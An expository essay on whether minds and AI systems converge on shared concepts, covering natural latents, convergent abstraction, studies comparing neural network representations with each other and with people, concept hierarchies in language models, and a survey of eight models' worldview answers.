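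- **Mediation.** Once we know the latent, X₁ gives us no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ), where Λ is the latent. If we don't know the temperature, finding that one chunk is hot tells us that the other is hot as well. If we do know it, the movements of the molecules in one chunk tell us practically nothing about those in the other.
- **Redundancy.** We can work out the latent from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Each chunk contains so many molecules that either would give us a very precise estimate of the temperature.

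A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

The central result is that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that X₁ and X₂ can share information only by way of the mediator, so whatever we can learn from either of them must be in the mediator too. For the exact case, we can prove it in a few steps:

1. Let Λ be a mediator and R a redundant latent. We can calculate R from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two calculations always give the same answer.
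2. Fix the value of Λ. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so the two calculations of R are independent as well.
3. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies. For example, if two separate coins each land heads with probability p, they match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 1 only when p is 0 or 1, which means that both coins always land the same way.
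4. So once we fix Λ, R has only one possible value. In other words, Λ determines R.

Any two natural latents for the same observations are therefore equivalent, meaning that each determines the other, as a temperature in Celsius determines the temperature in Fahrenheit. Suppose Alice's latent and Bob's latent are both natural. Alice's mediates and Bob's is redundant, so hers determines his. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that his determines hers.

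If Alice's latent is natural but Bob's is not, Bob's still determines Alice's but may contain more information. For instance, Alice might track the temperature, while Bob tracks the temperature and the position of one molecule. We could get Alice's concept from Bob's by ignoring the molecule.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, if Alice's latent mediates, she has this guarantee only if her latent is natural. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because once he knows X₁, learning it again tells him nothing more about X₂. He could also use X₂. We must therefore be able to work out Alice's latent from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

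The conditions rarely hold exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate version. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a biased coin and thinks every bias is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and finds the median, which is the face that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias is an exact mediator. The median is very nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same median.

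We can measure Carol's uncertainty in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin. If she knows the second batch, she has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. Most of it comes from coins whose chance of heads is within about 0.03 of one half, because the two batches of such a coin may well have different medians. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits, twice 0.058.

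The median is not a natural latent. If we know only that heads came up more often, we don't know whether it came up 60 or 90 per cent of the time, so we could still learn more about one batch by looking at the other. The coin's bias, by contrast, explains the whole connection between the batches, and either batch gives a close estimate of it.

### Where the guarantee stops

A natural latent doesn't always exist. Suppose two witnesses each say whether the cat that broke a vase was black. Each is equally likely to answer yes or no, and they give the same answer three-quarters of the time, so all four combinations of answers can occur. A latent that has the same value whichever witness we ask must have the same value for all four combinations, so it can't tell us anything or explain why the witnesses tend to agree.

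The same example shows that two minds can make the same predictions without sharing concepts. Alice thinks the witnesses tend to agree because both saw the cat, and each reports its colour correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Bob thinks the second witness never saw the cat and copies the first, but gets the answer wrong a quarter of the time. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of answers. But Alice's latent is the colour of the cat and Bob's is what the first witness said, and neither determines the other. If they had a new kind of observation, such as a photograph, they could settle the matter.

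Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide up what they observe. Suppose that, instead of dividing the gas into chunks, Bob puts the positions of all the molecules in X₁ and all their speeds in X₂. For an ideal gas in equilibrium, he can't learn anything about the speeds or the temperature from the positions, so temperature fails the redundancy condition, even though the gas is the same. Dividing the world by place seems natural to us, but the theorem assumes that the agents share a division and doesn't explain why they would.

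Finally, Bob might never use a concept that we could work out from his. A recording of every molecule's movements determines the temperature, but someone could keep such a recording without ever thinking about temperature. Wentworth and Lorell give two plausible reasons to expect minds to use natural latents, though they prove neither. A natural latent is the smallest amount of information that fully explains the connection between two observations, so a mind with limited capacity will tend to keep it and drop the rest. It is also the largest amount of information we could recover from either observation alone, so a mind that can't rely on any single input will tend to track it.

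### Could "mind" or "purpose" qualify?

Temperature is very different from a worldview concept such as "mind". We can test "mind" by taking X₁ to be what something does in the morning, X₂ to be what it does in the afternoon, and the latent variable to be whether it has a mind.

Redundancy holds fairly well, because one morning is usually enough to tell that a cat has a mind and a stone doesn't, though a sleeping cat or a chatbot might be harder. Mediation fails, because knowing that an animal has a mind doesn't explain why it chases mice both in the morning and in the afternoon. We also need to know that it is a cat. A richer latent that included everything the cat wants, remembers and fears would explain more of the connection, but we couldn't learn all of that in one morning.

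"Has a mind" is therefore not a natural latent here, but because it is redundant, any latent that fully explained the connection between morning and afternoon would determine, at least approximately, whether the thing has a mind. An AI with a complete explanation of cats and stones could in principle work out which of them have minds in our sense. But it could work out "has a mind or is a teapot" just as well, and the theorem gives it no reason to prefer our concept.

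The worldview question about minds is whether they are entirely physical. If two agents agree about everything the cat will do and disagree only about that, observing the cat in the morning or afternoon won't reveal the answer, so the latent fails the redundancy condition. In the eighteenth century, many scientists thought that heat was a weightless fluid called caloric, while others thought it was motion. Both sides could use a thermometer, and they shared the concept of temperature, which later theories kept. Two minds might similarly share a concept of hunger and disagree about whether hunger is physical. The caloric dispute eventually ended because the two theories made different predictions, but it is not clear that theories of mind do.

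The theorem applies more easily to people's purposes than to nature's. Suppose Ann buys a train ticket to Leeds and irons her suit because she has a job interview there. Her purpose explains why the two actions go together. We couldn't infer the interview from the ticket alone, but we might from a full record of either her morning or her afternoon. If so, her purpose could be close to a natural latent.

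But if illness has a purpose and sick goats recover equally often either way, as in the vet example, we can't discover the purpose by observing any group of goats, so it can't be part of a natural latent. That doesn't prove Bob wrong if he believes in it. Two goats in one barn may fall ill together because of an infection, and Bob can think about both the infection and its purpose. We can still work out Alice's natural latent, the infection, from Bob's latent. Bob can still believe in the purpose without contradicting the theorem, though keeping track of it takes him some effort.

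"Person" may do better than either. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems in which some features last while the others become thoroughly mixed up over time. The lasting features are approximately a natural latent between an earlier state and a later one. A person's face, memories and habits mostly last from one year to the next, while moods don't. This would give different minds a reason to recognise lasting persons, but it wouldn't settle whether someone who had lost all their memories was still the same person.

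### Shorter descriptions

If Bob's extra concept uses resources without helping him predict anything, perhaps a well-designed mind would drop it. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes a general argument of this kind. Computation uses energy, so every physical mind is under pressure to describe the world briefly. An exact description of the atoms in an apple would need about 10²⁵ numbers. If a mind treats the apple as a single object, a few numbers for its position and movement are often enough. Arithmetic saves effort too, because someone who knows that 3 + 2 = 5 doesn't need to learn it again for sheep and for coins.

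Brevity could also supply the weighting that Watanabe's theorem calls for. The difficulty is that the length of a description depends on the language. In the 1960s Andrey Kolmogorov and others worked out how much it depends on it. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest computer program that produces some data x. If Bob has a program that interprets Alice's programming language, he can put it in front of any program of hers and run the result. Therefore

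K(x) in Bob's language ≤ K(x) in Alice's language + c,

where c is the length of the interpreter. The same is true in the other direction, with an interpreter for Bob's language. The important point is that c is the same for all data, however much of it there is.

This hardly matters for everyday objects, because treating an apple as an object saves so many bits that no reasonable change of language could cancel the saving. But the constant can determine which of two theories is shorter when their lengths are close. Suppose both interpreters are 1,000 bits long, and in Alice's language theory A takes 5,000 bits and theory B takes 5,400. In Bob's language, each length can differ by up to 1,000 bits, so A might take 5,600 and B 5,200. Alice would then prefer A and Bob would prefer B. If B were a million bits longer than A in Alice's language, they would both prefer A.

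"Green" and "grue" are close rivals of this kind, so brevity is a reason to prefer "green" only if we already have a reason to start from a language like ours. New emeralds will help us choose between them from 2050 onwards, because anyone who predicted the wrong colour will have to add a correction for every stone.

Evidence can't decide between worldviews that make exactly the same predictions, just as the vet's odds never changed. If one worldview needs a vast number of special assumptions, minds with very different languages may still agree to reject it. If two are about equally simple, which one a mind chooses may depend on the language it thinks in.

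A mind also has to use its concepts in a limited time. The laws of physics take up little space, but predicting a cat's behavior from them would take far too long. Short descriptions can therefore be slow to use, and two minds that make different trade-offs between memory and time may prefer different concepts.

### Natural, or only convergent?

Minds could share a concept because of how the world is structured, which is the natural abstraction hypothesis, or only because they learned under similar pressures in similar environments. Kulveit's *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* defends the second, more modest explanation. Under that explanation, changing the pressures or the learner's design might make the shared concept disappear.

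Kulveit distinguishes several ways environments can be alike, which lead to different predictions about the concepts aliens would have. Any aliens in our universe should have the concepts of arithmetic, geometry, cause and approximate object, because they share our physics. If they are also roughly our size and live at roughly our speed, they should have concepts like liquid, container, tool and obstacle. Only aliens who studied the Earth or learned from human writing, as today's AIs did, would have the concepts of chair, money and promise.

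Both hypotheses predict agreement, so finding agreement doesn't show which is right. The agreement may also be superficial. Kulveit gives the example of image classifiers, which agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples but can label an apple a toaster after a barely visible change to the picture.

In the comments, a reader who favours natural abstractions says the difference between the two hypotheses is unclear. The reader thinks the pressures that matter are to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, and that practically every mind is under both. If so, concepts that minds converge on under those pressures are also natural in the relevant sense. This seems right for concepts that arise from those pressures alone. The disagreement is then about how many such concepts there are, and the reader guesses that "good", as people understand it, is not one of them.

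Other commenters argue about whether natural groupings exist. One points out that what counts as a cluster depends on the measurements we choose. For example, colours that are close together when measured by red, green and blue can be far apart when measured by hue, saturation and lightness. Another replies that information theory doesn't depend on this choice, and gives the example of a computer that draws dots from two overlapping groups and then warps the picture until no clusters are visible, but the shortest rule for producing the dots still involves two groups.

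The reply is partly right. Alice can describe each chunk of gas in whatever units or coordinates she likes, and temperature will still be a natural latent. But this doesn't hold if she mixes the chunks together, as Bob did when he separated positions from speeds. And which rule is shortest again depends on the language used to write it. With a complicated enough warp, a computer can make dots from a single group look exactly like dots from two.

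*Abstractions are not Natural* goes further than Kulveit and argues that minds that share concepts do so almost entirely because they are alike. It claims that for any concept, changing a mind's senses, environment, limits or goals can produce a mind that lacks it. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera won't have a concept of blue, and people don't naturally share the honeybee's concept of a dance that tells other bees where the flowers are. If the hypothesis covers only minds that are alike in all these ways, it is close to the trivial claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

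The defender in the comments accepts the point about environments but rejects the others. People can't see radio waves or ultraviolet light, yet they developed concepts of both as they became more capable. Another commenter mentions that people who are both deaf and blind can still learn the concepts others use. People have also learned what the honeybee's dance means, after years of study. The post answers that they learned it because they specifically wanted to understand bees, and that this is hardly natural convergence.

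The two programs that colour squares on a grid are a similar case. One groups the squares into top and bottom, and the other groups them into rim and middle. A commenter suggests putting both programs on the same board. Each would then have to predict what the other would do next, so a capable enough program would learn both groupings. But it would learn the other's grouping as a fact about the other program and might not use it for anything else.

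Altair suggested a compromise in the conversation that led to the post. Small changes to a mind's goals might change its concepts only slightly, so that only an enormously different goal would produce very different concepts. A concept could then be natural even if some strange mind lacked it. To test this, somebody would have to define how to measure the difference between two sets of goals and between two sets of concepts.

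The defender says that a lack of convergence among broadly capable systems with different goals and constraints would count against the hypothesis.

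## Do separately trained AI systems organise the world alike?

Researchers can look for convergence directly by comparing AI systems that different teams trained on different data. A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers called the input's representation. We can think of each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, so inputs with similar representations are close together.

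We can compare two networks by checking whether the same inputs are close together in both. Comparing them number by number is uninformative because each network has its own axes, like two maps of one town with different coordinates.

### Counting shared neighbours

One common measure is the nearest-neighbour overlap:

1. Give both networks the same n items. If one network takes images and the other takes text, use photographs and their captions.
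2. For each item, list the k other items that are closest to it in each network.
3. Work out what fraction of the k items are on both lists.
4. Average this fraction over all the items.

Suppose we have six captioned photographs and count two neighbours for each.

| Item | Nearest two in the image network | Nearest two in the language network | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog, lizard | dog, lizard | 1 |
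| dog | cat, lizard | cat, lizard | 1 |
| lizard | fern, cat | cat, dog | 0.5 |
| fern | lizard, cat | lizard, dog | 0.5 |
| bus | lorry, dog | lorry, cat | 0.5 |
| lorry | bus, dog | bus, dog | 1 |

The average is 4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75. One disagreement is about the lizard, which the image network puts next to the fern, perhaps because both are green.

Two unrelated networks would also overlap somewhat by chance. If the second network's lists were random, each of the other five items would have a 2 in 5 chance of being on any given list, so the average overlap would be 0.4, or k/(n − 1) in general. With only six items, a score of 0.75 is therefore less impressive than it looks. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, chance overlap is about 0.01.

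### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different kinds of data and for different tasks. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's view that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms. Much of their evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each captioned image, they found the other captions that a language model represented most similarly and the other images that a vision network represented most similarly. The better the language model was at language tasks, the more of those captions belonged to those images.

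If capable networks converge in this way, that is some of the most direct evidence available for Altair's claim about AIs. However, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can score higher on similarity measures even if they have nothing in common.

One reason is width, which is how many numbers a representation contains. Some measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole arrangement of points and not just the neighbours. Suppose two networks produce independent random numbers, d₁ per item in one and d₂ in the other. There are d₁ × d₂ ways to pair a number from one network with a number from the other, and over n items each pair has an accidental squared correlation of about 1/(n − 1). The accidental correlations therefore add up to about

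d₁ × d₂ / (n − 1).

CKA divides the raw similarity between two networks by a measure of each network's similarity to itself, but the score expected by chance still grows with width, the number of values a network uses to represent each item. Some of the networks in these comparisons used eight times as many values per item as there were items.

The other reason is depth. A network processes its input in layers, each with its own representation. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 12 and 24 layers give 288 chances for an accidental match, while networks with 24 and 80 layers give 1,920.

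Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions among the photographs and finding the best match between layers again. They repeat this many times, and the score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffles exceed becomes the new zero. If the real score is 0.30 and the new zero is 0.20, the corrected score is (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.125.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Chance overlap is k/(n − 1) whatever the width, so there was much less to correct.

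Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on how far apart they are or how they are arranged overall. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. This is a mixed result for Altair, because a division such as that between living and non-living things would be part of the overall arrangement.

### Broad categories and fine detail

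Sharing nearest neighbours is weaker evidence that two models organise the world alike when there are few items to choose from. Among 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have only a few other vehicles to be near. Among millions, a vision network can match it to another car in the same pose while a language model matches it to a caption about the same make of car, so the models can choose different neighbours even when both choices are reasonable.

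In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in a vision network with its ten nearest in a language model. The overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when they increased the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million. When they compared the nearest 1 per cent of items instead, the overlap stayed about the same as the number of items grew. They concluded that the two kinds of network agree about broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

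The fall is at least partly an effect of scale, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a larger collection. But scale doesn't explain why two vision networks, or two language models, still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Networks trained on the same kind of data also represent fine detail similarly.

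Even the broad agreement is incomplete. Koepke and colleagues used photographs from 1,000 categories, averaged each category into a single point, and compared the distances between these points across models. The correlation was 0.79 between vision and language models, and at least 0.94 between any two of the vision networks.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that some large-scale structure does converge. It joins all the items in each model into a tree with the shortest possible total length, as a planner might connect towns with as little road as possible. It then pairs vision models with language models and counts the links that the two trees in each pair share. All 204 pairs shared more links than chance would explain, and more capable models generally shared more. But such a tree always links each item to its nearest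 neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. This makes the result weaker evidence of large-scale agreement than it seems.

They also gave less credit for shared links whose lengths differed. Under one rule, a link that was 10 per cent longer in one network counted as 0.39 of a match. This rule cut the average score to 35 per cent of what it had been for the trees and 39 per cent for nearest neighbours. So on both measures, the networks are much more alike in which things they relate than in how closely they relate them.

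Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that this pattern arises because a representation is roughly a sum of attributes, so that a cat might be furry plus four-legged plus domestic. Two networks can represent a cat with the same attributes but weight them differently. Both will then often place cats near dogs, but at different distances. The researchers also found that models represent common words more similarly than rare ones, which suggests that some of the difference between models comes from too few examples and would shrink with more data.

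### Does agreement keep growing?

The Platonic hypothesis predicts that agreement will increase as models improve. When Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with newer language models, the overlap with vision networks levelled off as the models got better at reasoning and general knowledge.

The captions may be part of the problem. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) measured how strongly 21 language models' general knowledge correlated with their overlap with a vision network. The correlation was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, untidy captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions of what each photograph shows. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so how informative a caption is matters more than its length. Skill at mathematical word problems had no significant correlation with overlap, which makes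 sense because a model can get better at algebra without learning what things look like.

In the same study, the overlap between vision and language models reached just over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models that learn from the same kind of data. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) suggests a reason for the gap. Its theorem covers networks that learn by predicting one view of a situation from another. If two such networks learn from views of the same world, and their training examples pair up the same states of that world, their representations will be identical except for a rotation. A rotation only changes the axes, so these networks would have converged in Altair's sense. Ordinary language models learn by predicting the next word, which doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. A text network with 33 million parameters (adjustable numbers),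 trained the way the theorem describes, matched language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the original test.

The theorem is encouraging for Altair, but it requires strong conditions. It applies to networks that learn from matching examples of the same world, whereas people with different worldviews, and perhaps AIs, may disagree about which situations count as the same.

### Does the design of the network matter?

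In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested networks that predict what will happen next in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a table with a rope on it. Every predictor had the same design, but each received its images through a different vision network. During training, the predictors whose vision networks were transformers, the design behind most current language models, mostly became more alike. The predictor whose vision network was a ResNet, an older design, stayed different.

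The ResNet version was also the worst at planning in most of the environments. When the task was to push an object into place, it succeeded 26 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the best version. Altair could reply that the ResNet version wasn't advanced enough to converge, but in the maze it succeeded 76 per cent of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer versions, and its representation was still the least similar. So in at least one case, two systems were about equally good at a task and organised it differently. These are small networks in simple environments, and we may learn little from them about far more capable systems.

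### What does a representation represent?

Even perfect agreement between networks would not settle what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies to networks a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a pattern in a network appears whenever a picture contains a dog, and occasionally when it contains a horse in poor light. We could say that the pattern represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and is always right. The correlation between pattern and picture is the same under both interpretations.

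Finding the same pattern in a second network doesn't help us choose between the two descriptions, because both fit that network too. Landau and Keren think we have to look at what the rest of the system does with the pattern. If a robot throws a ball whenever the pattern appears, and its designers wanted it to play with dogs, we have a reason to call the pattern's appearance for a horse a mistake.

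Some researchers conclude that the evidence so far is compatible with the weaker claim that networks develop similar useful structures without converging on reality itself. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that networks share a good deal of structure but reject the Platonic conclusion that they are converging on reality, partly because all the training data comes from human life on Earth. The point about training data is a better objection to the claim that the shared concepts are correct than to the claim that AIs will converge.

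### The fox, the starfish and the cat

The studies so far compare networks with one another, mostly using photographs of ordinary things. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) compared vision networks with people at higher levels of the conceptual hierarchy in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in November 2025.

Researchers have compared people and vision networks using the odd-one-out task from psychology, in which someone sees three pictures and picks the one that doesn't belong. A network's choice is the picture left over after pairing the two with the most similar representations. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision networks pick the cat because they rely more on things like texture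 and background colour.

To test different levels of the hierarchy, the researchers collected judgements from 473 people in a dataset called Levels. Its coarse questions use three pictures from broadly different categories, while its fine questions use three from the same category. Its boundary questions test whether someone can tell where one category ends and another begins. The table shows how often the networks agreed with the majority of people. Random guessing would score 33 per cent.

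| Question | Original networks | After training on human-like judgements | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The original networks did well at boundaries, and some agreed with the majority more often than people did. On coarse questions, the worst of them did barely better than guessing. This is not surprising given the way many of them learn. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories has to tell a poodle from a golden retriever. But its training penalises it no more for calling a poodle a truck than for calling it a retriever, so training does little to make it group all the animals together.

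The retrained networks' coarse scores are higher than the human figure because the human figure averages how often each person agrees with the majority of the others, and some people give unusual answers. If four people out of five pick the starfish and one picks the cat, the average agreement is 80 per cent, while a network that picks the starfish scores 100 per cent. The retrained networks are better than a typical person at predicting the usual answer, but they don't necessarily understand the categories better.

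People also agreed with one another much less on coarse questions than on boundary questions, partly because many coarse questions have no obvious answer. Lampinen and Greff give the unclear case of some lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle. Someone could leave out the gazelle because it isn't red or yellow, or the booth because it isn't natural. If there is one correct way to group such things at the highest level, people don't reliably use it when they look at pictures.

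### Teaching the broad categories

Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained the networks in three steps:

1. They started with SigLIP, a network that had learned from images and their captions, and added a small layer trained on human odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 objects. This was the teacher.
2. The teacher produced millions of human-like judgements about a much larger set of photographs. The researchers called the result AligNet.
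3. They trained other vision networks to reproduce these judgements.

Before this training, one network put lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours and textures. Afterwards, it put them close to other animals. The networks also became more alike because they all had the same teacher. Someone who measured their similarity without knowing this might mistake it for independent agreement.

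The original networks were good at telling kinds of things apart but didn't organise those kinds as people do. This suggests that vision networks don't reliably learn broad human categories on their own, which is evidence against convergence at higher levels. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Abstraction Alignment* when they studied an image classifier's mistakes. Most of its confusions were between things that shared visual features such as colour but belonged to different human categories, which were based on biology and use.

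But the retrained networks were also better at other tasks. The researchers gave networks one labelled example of each category and asked them to classify new pictures. Retraining improved the results in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also improved accuracy on photographs that networks often get wrong and people don't, by up to 9.5 percentage points. If the concept "animal" helps a network classify unfamiliar pictures, a more capable network might learn it without this retraining.

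These tests favour human categories to some extent, because people chose the labels. A network that groups things as people do will more easily learn categories such as pets, birds and flowers from one example. A fairer test would use a task where success doesn't depend on human labels, such as predicting which animals will survive a cold winter.

In the first step of the training, the teacher's extra layer could only stretch, rotate and shift SigLIP's existing representation, yet this brought the teacher's accuracy to 61.7 per cent, close to the maximum of about 67 per cent that human consistency allows. The information needed for the broad categories was therefore already in SigLIP, though its original representation gave more weight to other things. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem leaves this possibility open, because a system doesn't necessarily use a concept that we can work out from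 its representation. SigLIP was also trained on captions, so it may have learned some of the categories from people's words.

Language alone had not solved the problem as of 2025. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handle both text and images. The two models did as well as the better original vision networks, or slightly better, but considerably worse than the retrained ones. Newer models may do better.

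When an AI's categories differ from people's, the AI isn't always wrong. Boggust and colleagues asked four medical experts to compare the labels in a hospital dataset with a standard hierarchy of diseases. They found labels that didn't follow the hierarchy, but also problems in the hierarchy itself, some of which the World Health Organization had recently corrected. If people's highest-level concepts are wrong, as Altair thinks most people's are, training AIs to imitate human judgements would teach them our errors.

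This mostly concerns vision networks, and "animal" is far below "reality" or "mind" in the hierarchy. Photographs contain many cats but very little that would lead a network to form a concept of purpose.

### Hierarchies inside language models

Language models are a better place to look for abstract concepts, because people write about such concepts. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They confirmed that words closer together in WordNet tend to appear near each other more often in text. They also proved that, for an idealised hierarchy, this pattern is enough to make a simple word model separate the broadest categories first.

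A small example shows why. Take the words "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree". Suppose the association between each word and itself is 1, between two animals or two plants it is 0.5, and between an animal and a plant it is 0.2. The strength of a contrast depends on how strongly the words on each side go together and how weakly they go with the words on the other side:

- Animals against plants: 1 + 0.5 − (2 × 0.2) = 1.1
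- Bird against fish: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5
- Flower against tree: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

The broad contrast is the strongest, so a model that can keep only a few contrasts will keep that one. If s is the association within a category and c is the association between categories, the broad contrast has strength 1 + s − 2c and the fine one has strength 1 − s, so the broad one is stronger whenever s is greater than c.

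Nava and Wyart found this pattern in word2vec, a simple model that learns from which words appear together, and in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. In both, one of the main directions of variation among words for living things separated animals from plants, and later ones separated birds from fish and flowers from trees. So these language models put the broad division first, unlike many vision networks.

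In 2025 Kiho Park and colleagues reported that language models represent a specific concept roughly as the general concept plus an independent refinement, so that "bird" is "animal" plus whatever makes birds different from other animals. Nava and Wyart got approximately the same pattern from word statistics alone, which weakens the case that it is a design suited to reasoning about categories. Two language models that share a hierarchy may do so simply because they learned from similar text, and word2vec shows that a system needs very little intelligence to learn it.

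In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked in four models for a simple mathematical step from the representation of a specific concept, such as Osaka, to that of a more general one, such as Japan. They then tested the same kind of step on parts of the concept hierarchy that they hadn't used to find it. They did this for places, people, organisations, living things and research topics. Depending on the model and the subject, the method found the right general concept between 53 and 98 per cent of the time, excluding cases where the models couldn't answer correctly to begin with.

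The researchers also checked whether the models use this information. When a model was about to complete "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for being part of France and added the one for being part of Germany. Changes like this made the new answer more likely than the old one in 12 to 75 per cent of cases. This is better evidence than similarity alone because it shows that the representation affects what the model does, which Landau and Keren recommend testing.

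Some mistakes occurred only at the higher level. For one model, the method correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans, the group that includes whales, but then placed them among the fish. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports a different weakness. A hierarchy has to show that dogs and animals are related, and also that a dog is a kind of animal rather than the reverse. When the researchers reversed the order of the words in their test, accuracy changed by 0.24 even for the Llama model.

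In Sakata and colleagues' study, each of the five subject areas tended to have its own region of the representation, although the hierarchies in these regions had similar shapes. The highest concepts in these hierarchies were ones like "person" and "organism", so the study doesn't show whether the models join them under something more general, such as "object". If they don't, the hierarchies are separate trees with nothing above them, as Aristotle's categories were.

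Nava and Wyart tested trees that started from "cognition", a concept closer to "mind", and found the same progression from broad to fine. This shows that the models have learned how English words for mental things are organised, but not whether they rely on those concepts to explain anything.

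## Do AI systems share a worldview?

The simplest way to find out whether AI systems share a worldview is to ask them. Their answers are easier to compare than their internal representations but harder to interpret, because a language model can write as a religious believer in one conversation and as an atheist in the next.

### Eight models and 42 questions

Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave their 42 worldview questions to eight language models from six companies and published the results in November 2026. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. Each model answered every question ten times, each time in a new conversation with the options in a new order. The questions offer 119 positions in total, such as that the universe has no inherent design or that free will is real.

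The models agreed completely on 53 of the 119 positions, or 45 per cent. For each of these, either all eight models chose the position every time or none ever did. For example, they all answered that biology and environment both shape human nature, that the highest state of consciousness goes beyond the individual self, and that life is worth affirming.

The count of 53 overstates the agreement because it includes positions that no model chose. For example, all eight models preferred mutual reliance to both dependence and independence as the ideal relationship between people, and that one shared answer counts as three positions.

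Five positions divided the models most:

| Question | Position that divided the models |
|---|---|
| Where do moral principles come from? | Something beyond humans, such as God or a cosmic order |
| How can people change the world? | By prayer, ritual or magic, perhaps among other means |
| What kind of explanation is most illuminating? | Identifying causal mechanisms |
| Which sources of knowledge are reliable? | Tradition, perhaps among others |
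| Should the individual or the community come first? | The community |

The first three are about what kind of place the world is, so the models differ on some of the questions that matter most to Altair's guess. Only DeepSeek and Qwen, the two Chinese models, ever put the community first. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* describes a similar pattern in politics. Western models portrayed supporters of liberal values more favourably, while Chinese models favoured supporters of state stability. These differences probably come from where the developers work and what they train the models on.

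Some of the disagreement between models arises because a model's own answers vary from run to run. On average, two runs of the same model gave different answers to a question 13 per cent of the time, and runs of two different models did so 22 per cent of the time. Two models with the same tendencies would still differ about 13 per cent of the time, so only the other 9 percentage points reflect differences between models.

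Some of those differences may be only verbal. The question about free will offers two answers, that free will is real or that all behaviour is determined. Someone who thinks both are true, as many philosophers do, could choose either. Similarly, one model might choose prayer on the grounds that God answers prayers, and another on the grounds that prayer calms the person who prays.

### What changes the answers

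Developers usually build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, they train a base model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant, for example by training it on sample answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared the two stages using a shorter survey of 18 statements, which measures how much someone sees the world as good, safe, enticing and alive. A high score for "alive" means events seem to the respondent to happen on purpose. The eight models as a group scored lower than people on all four scales, and the gap was largest for "alive". The human scores came from 5,171 volunteers, mostly in the United States.

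The researchers then tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training. The base model scored within the human range for good, safe and alive, but the post-trained version scored below it on all three. This suggests that at least part of the models' shared outlook comes from turning them into assistants. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm may come to describe the world as more dangerous, but comparing one pair of models can't show which part of post-training was responsible.

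It is also unclear whether the post-trained model views the universe differently. Two of the five statements about an "alive" world are about the person answering, such as that the universe needs them for something important. An assistant that has learned to be modest about itself would reject these whatever it thought about purpose in nature. A base model has learned to continue text by many different authors, so its human-like scores may come from imitating them instead of holding one view.

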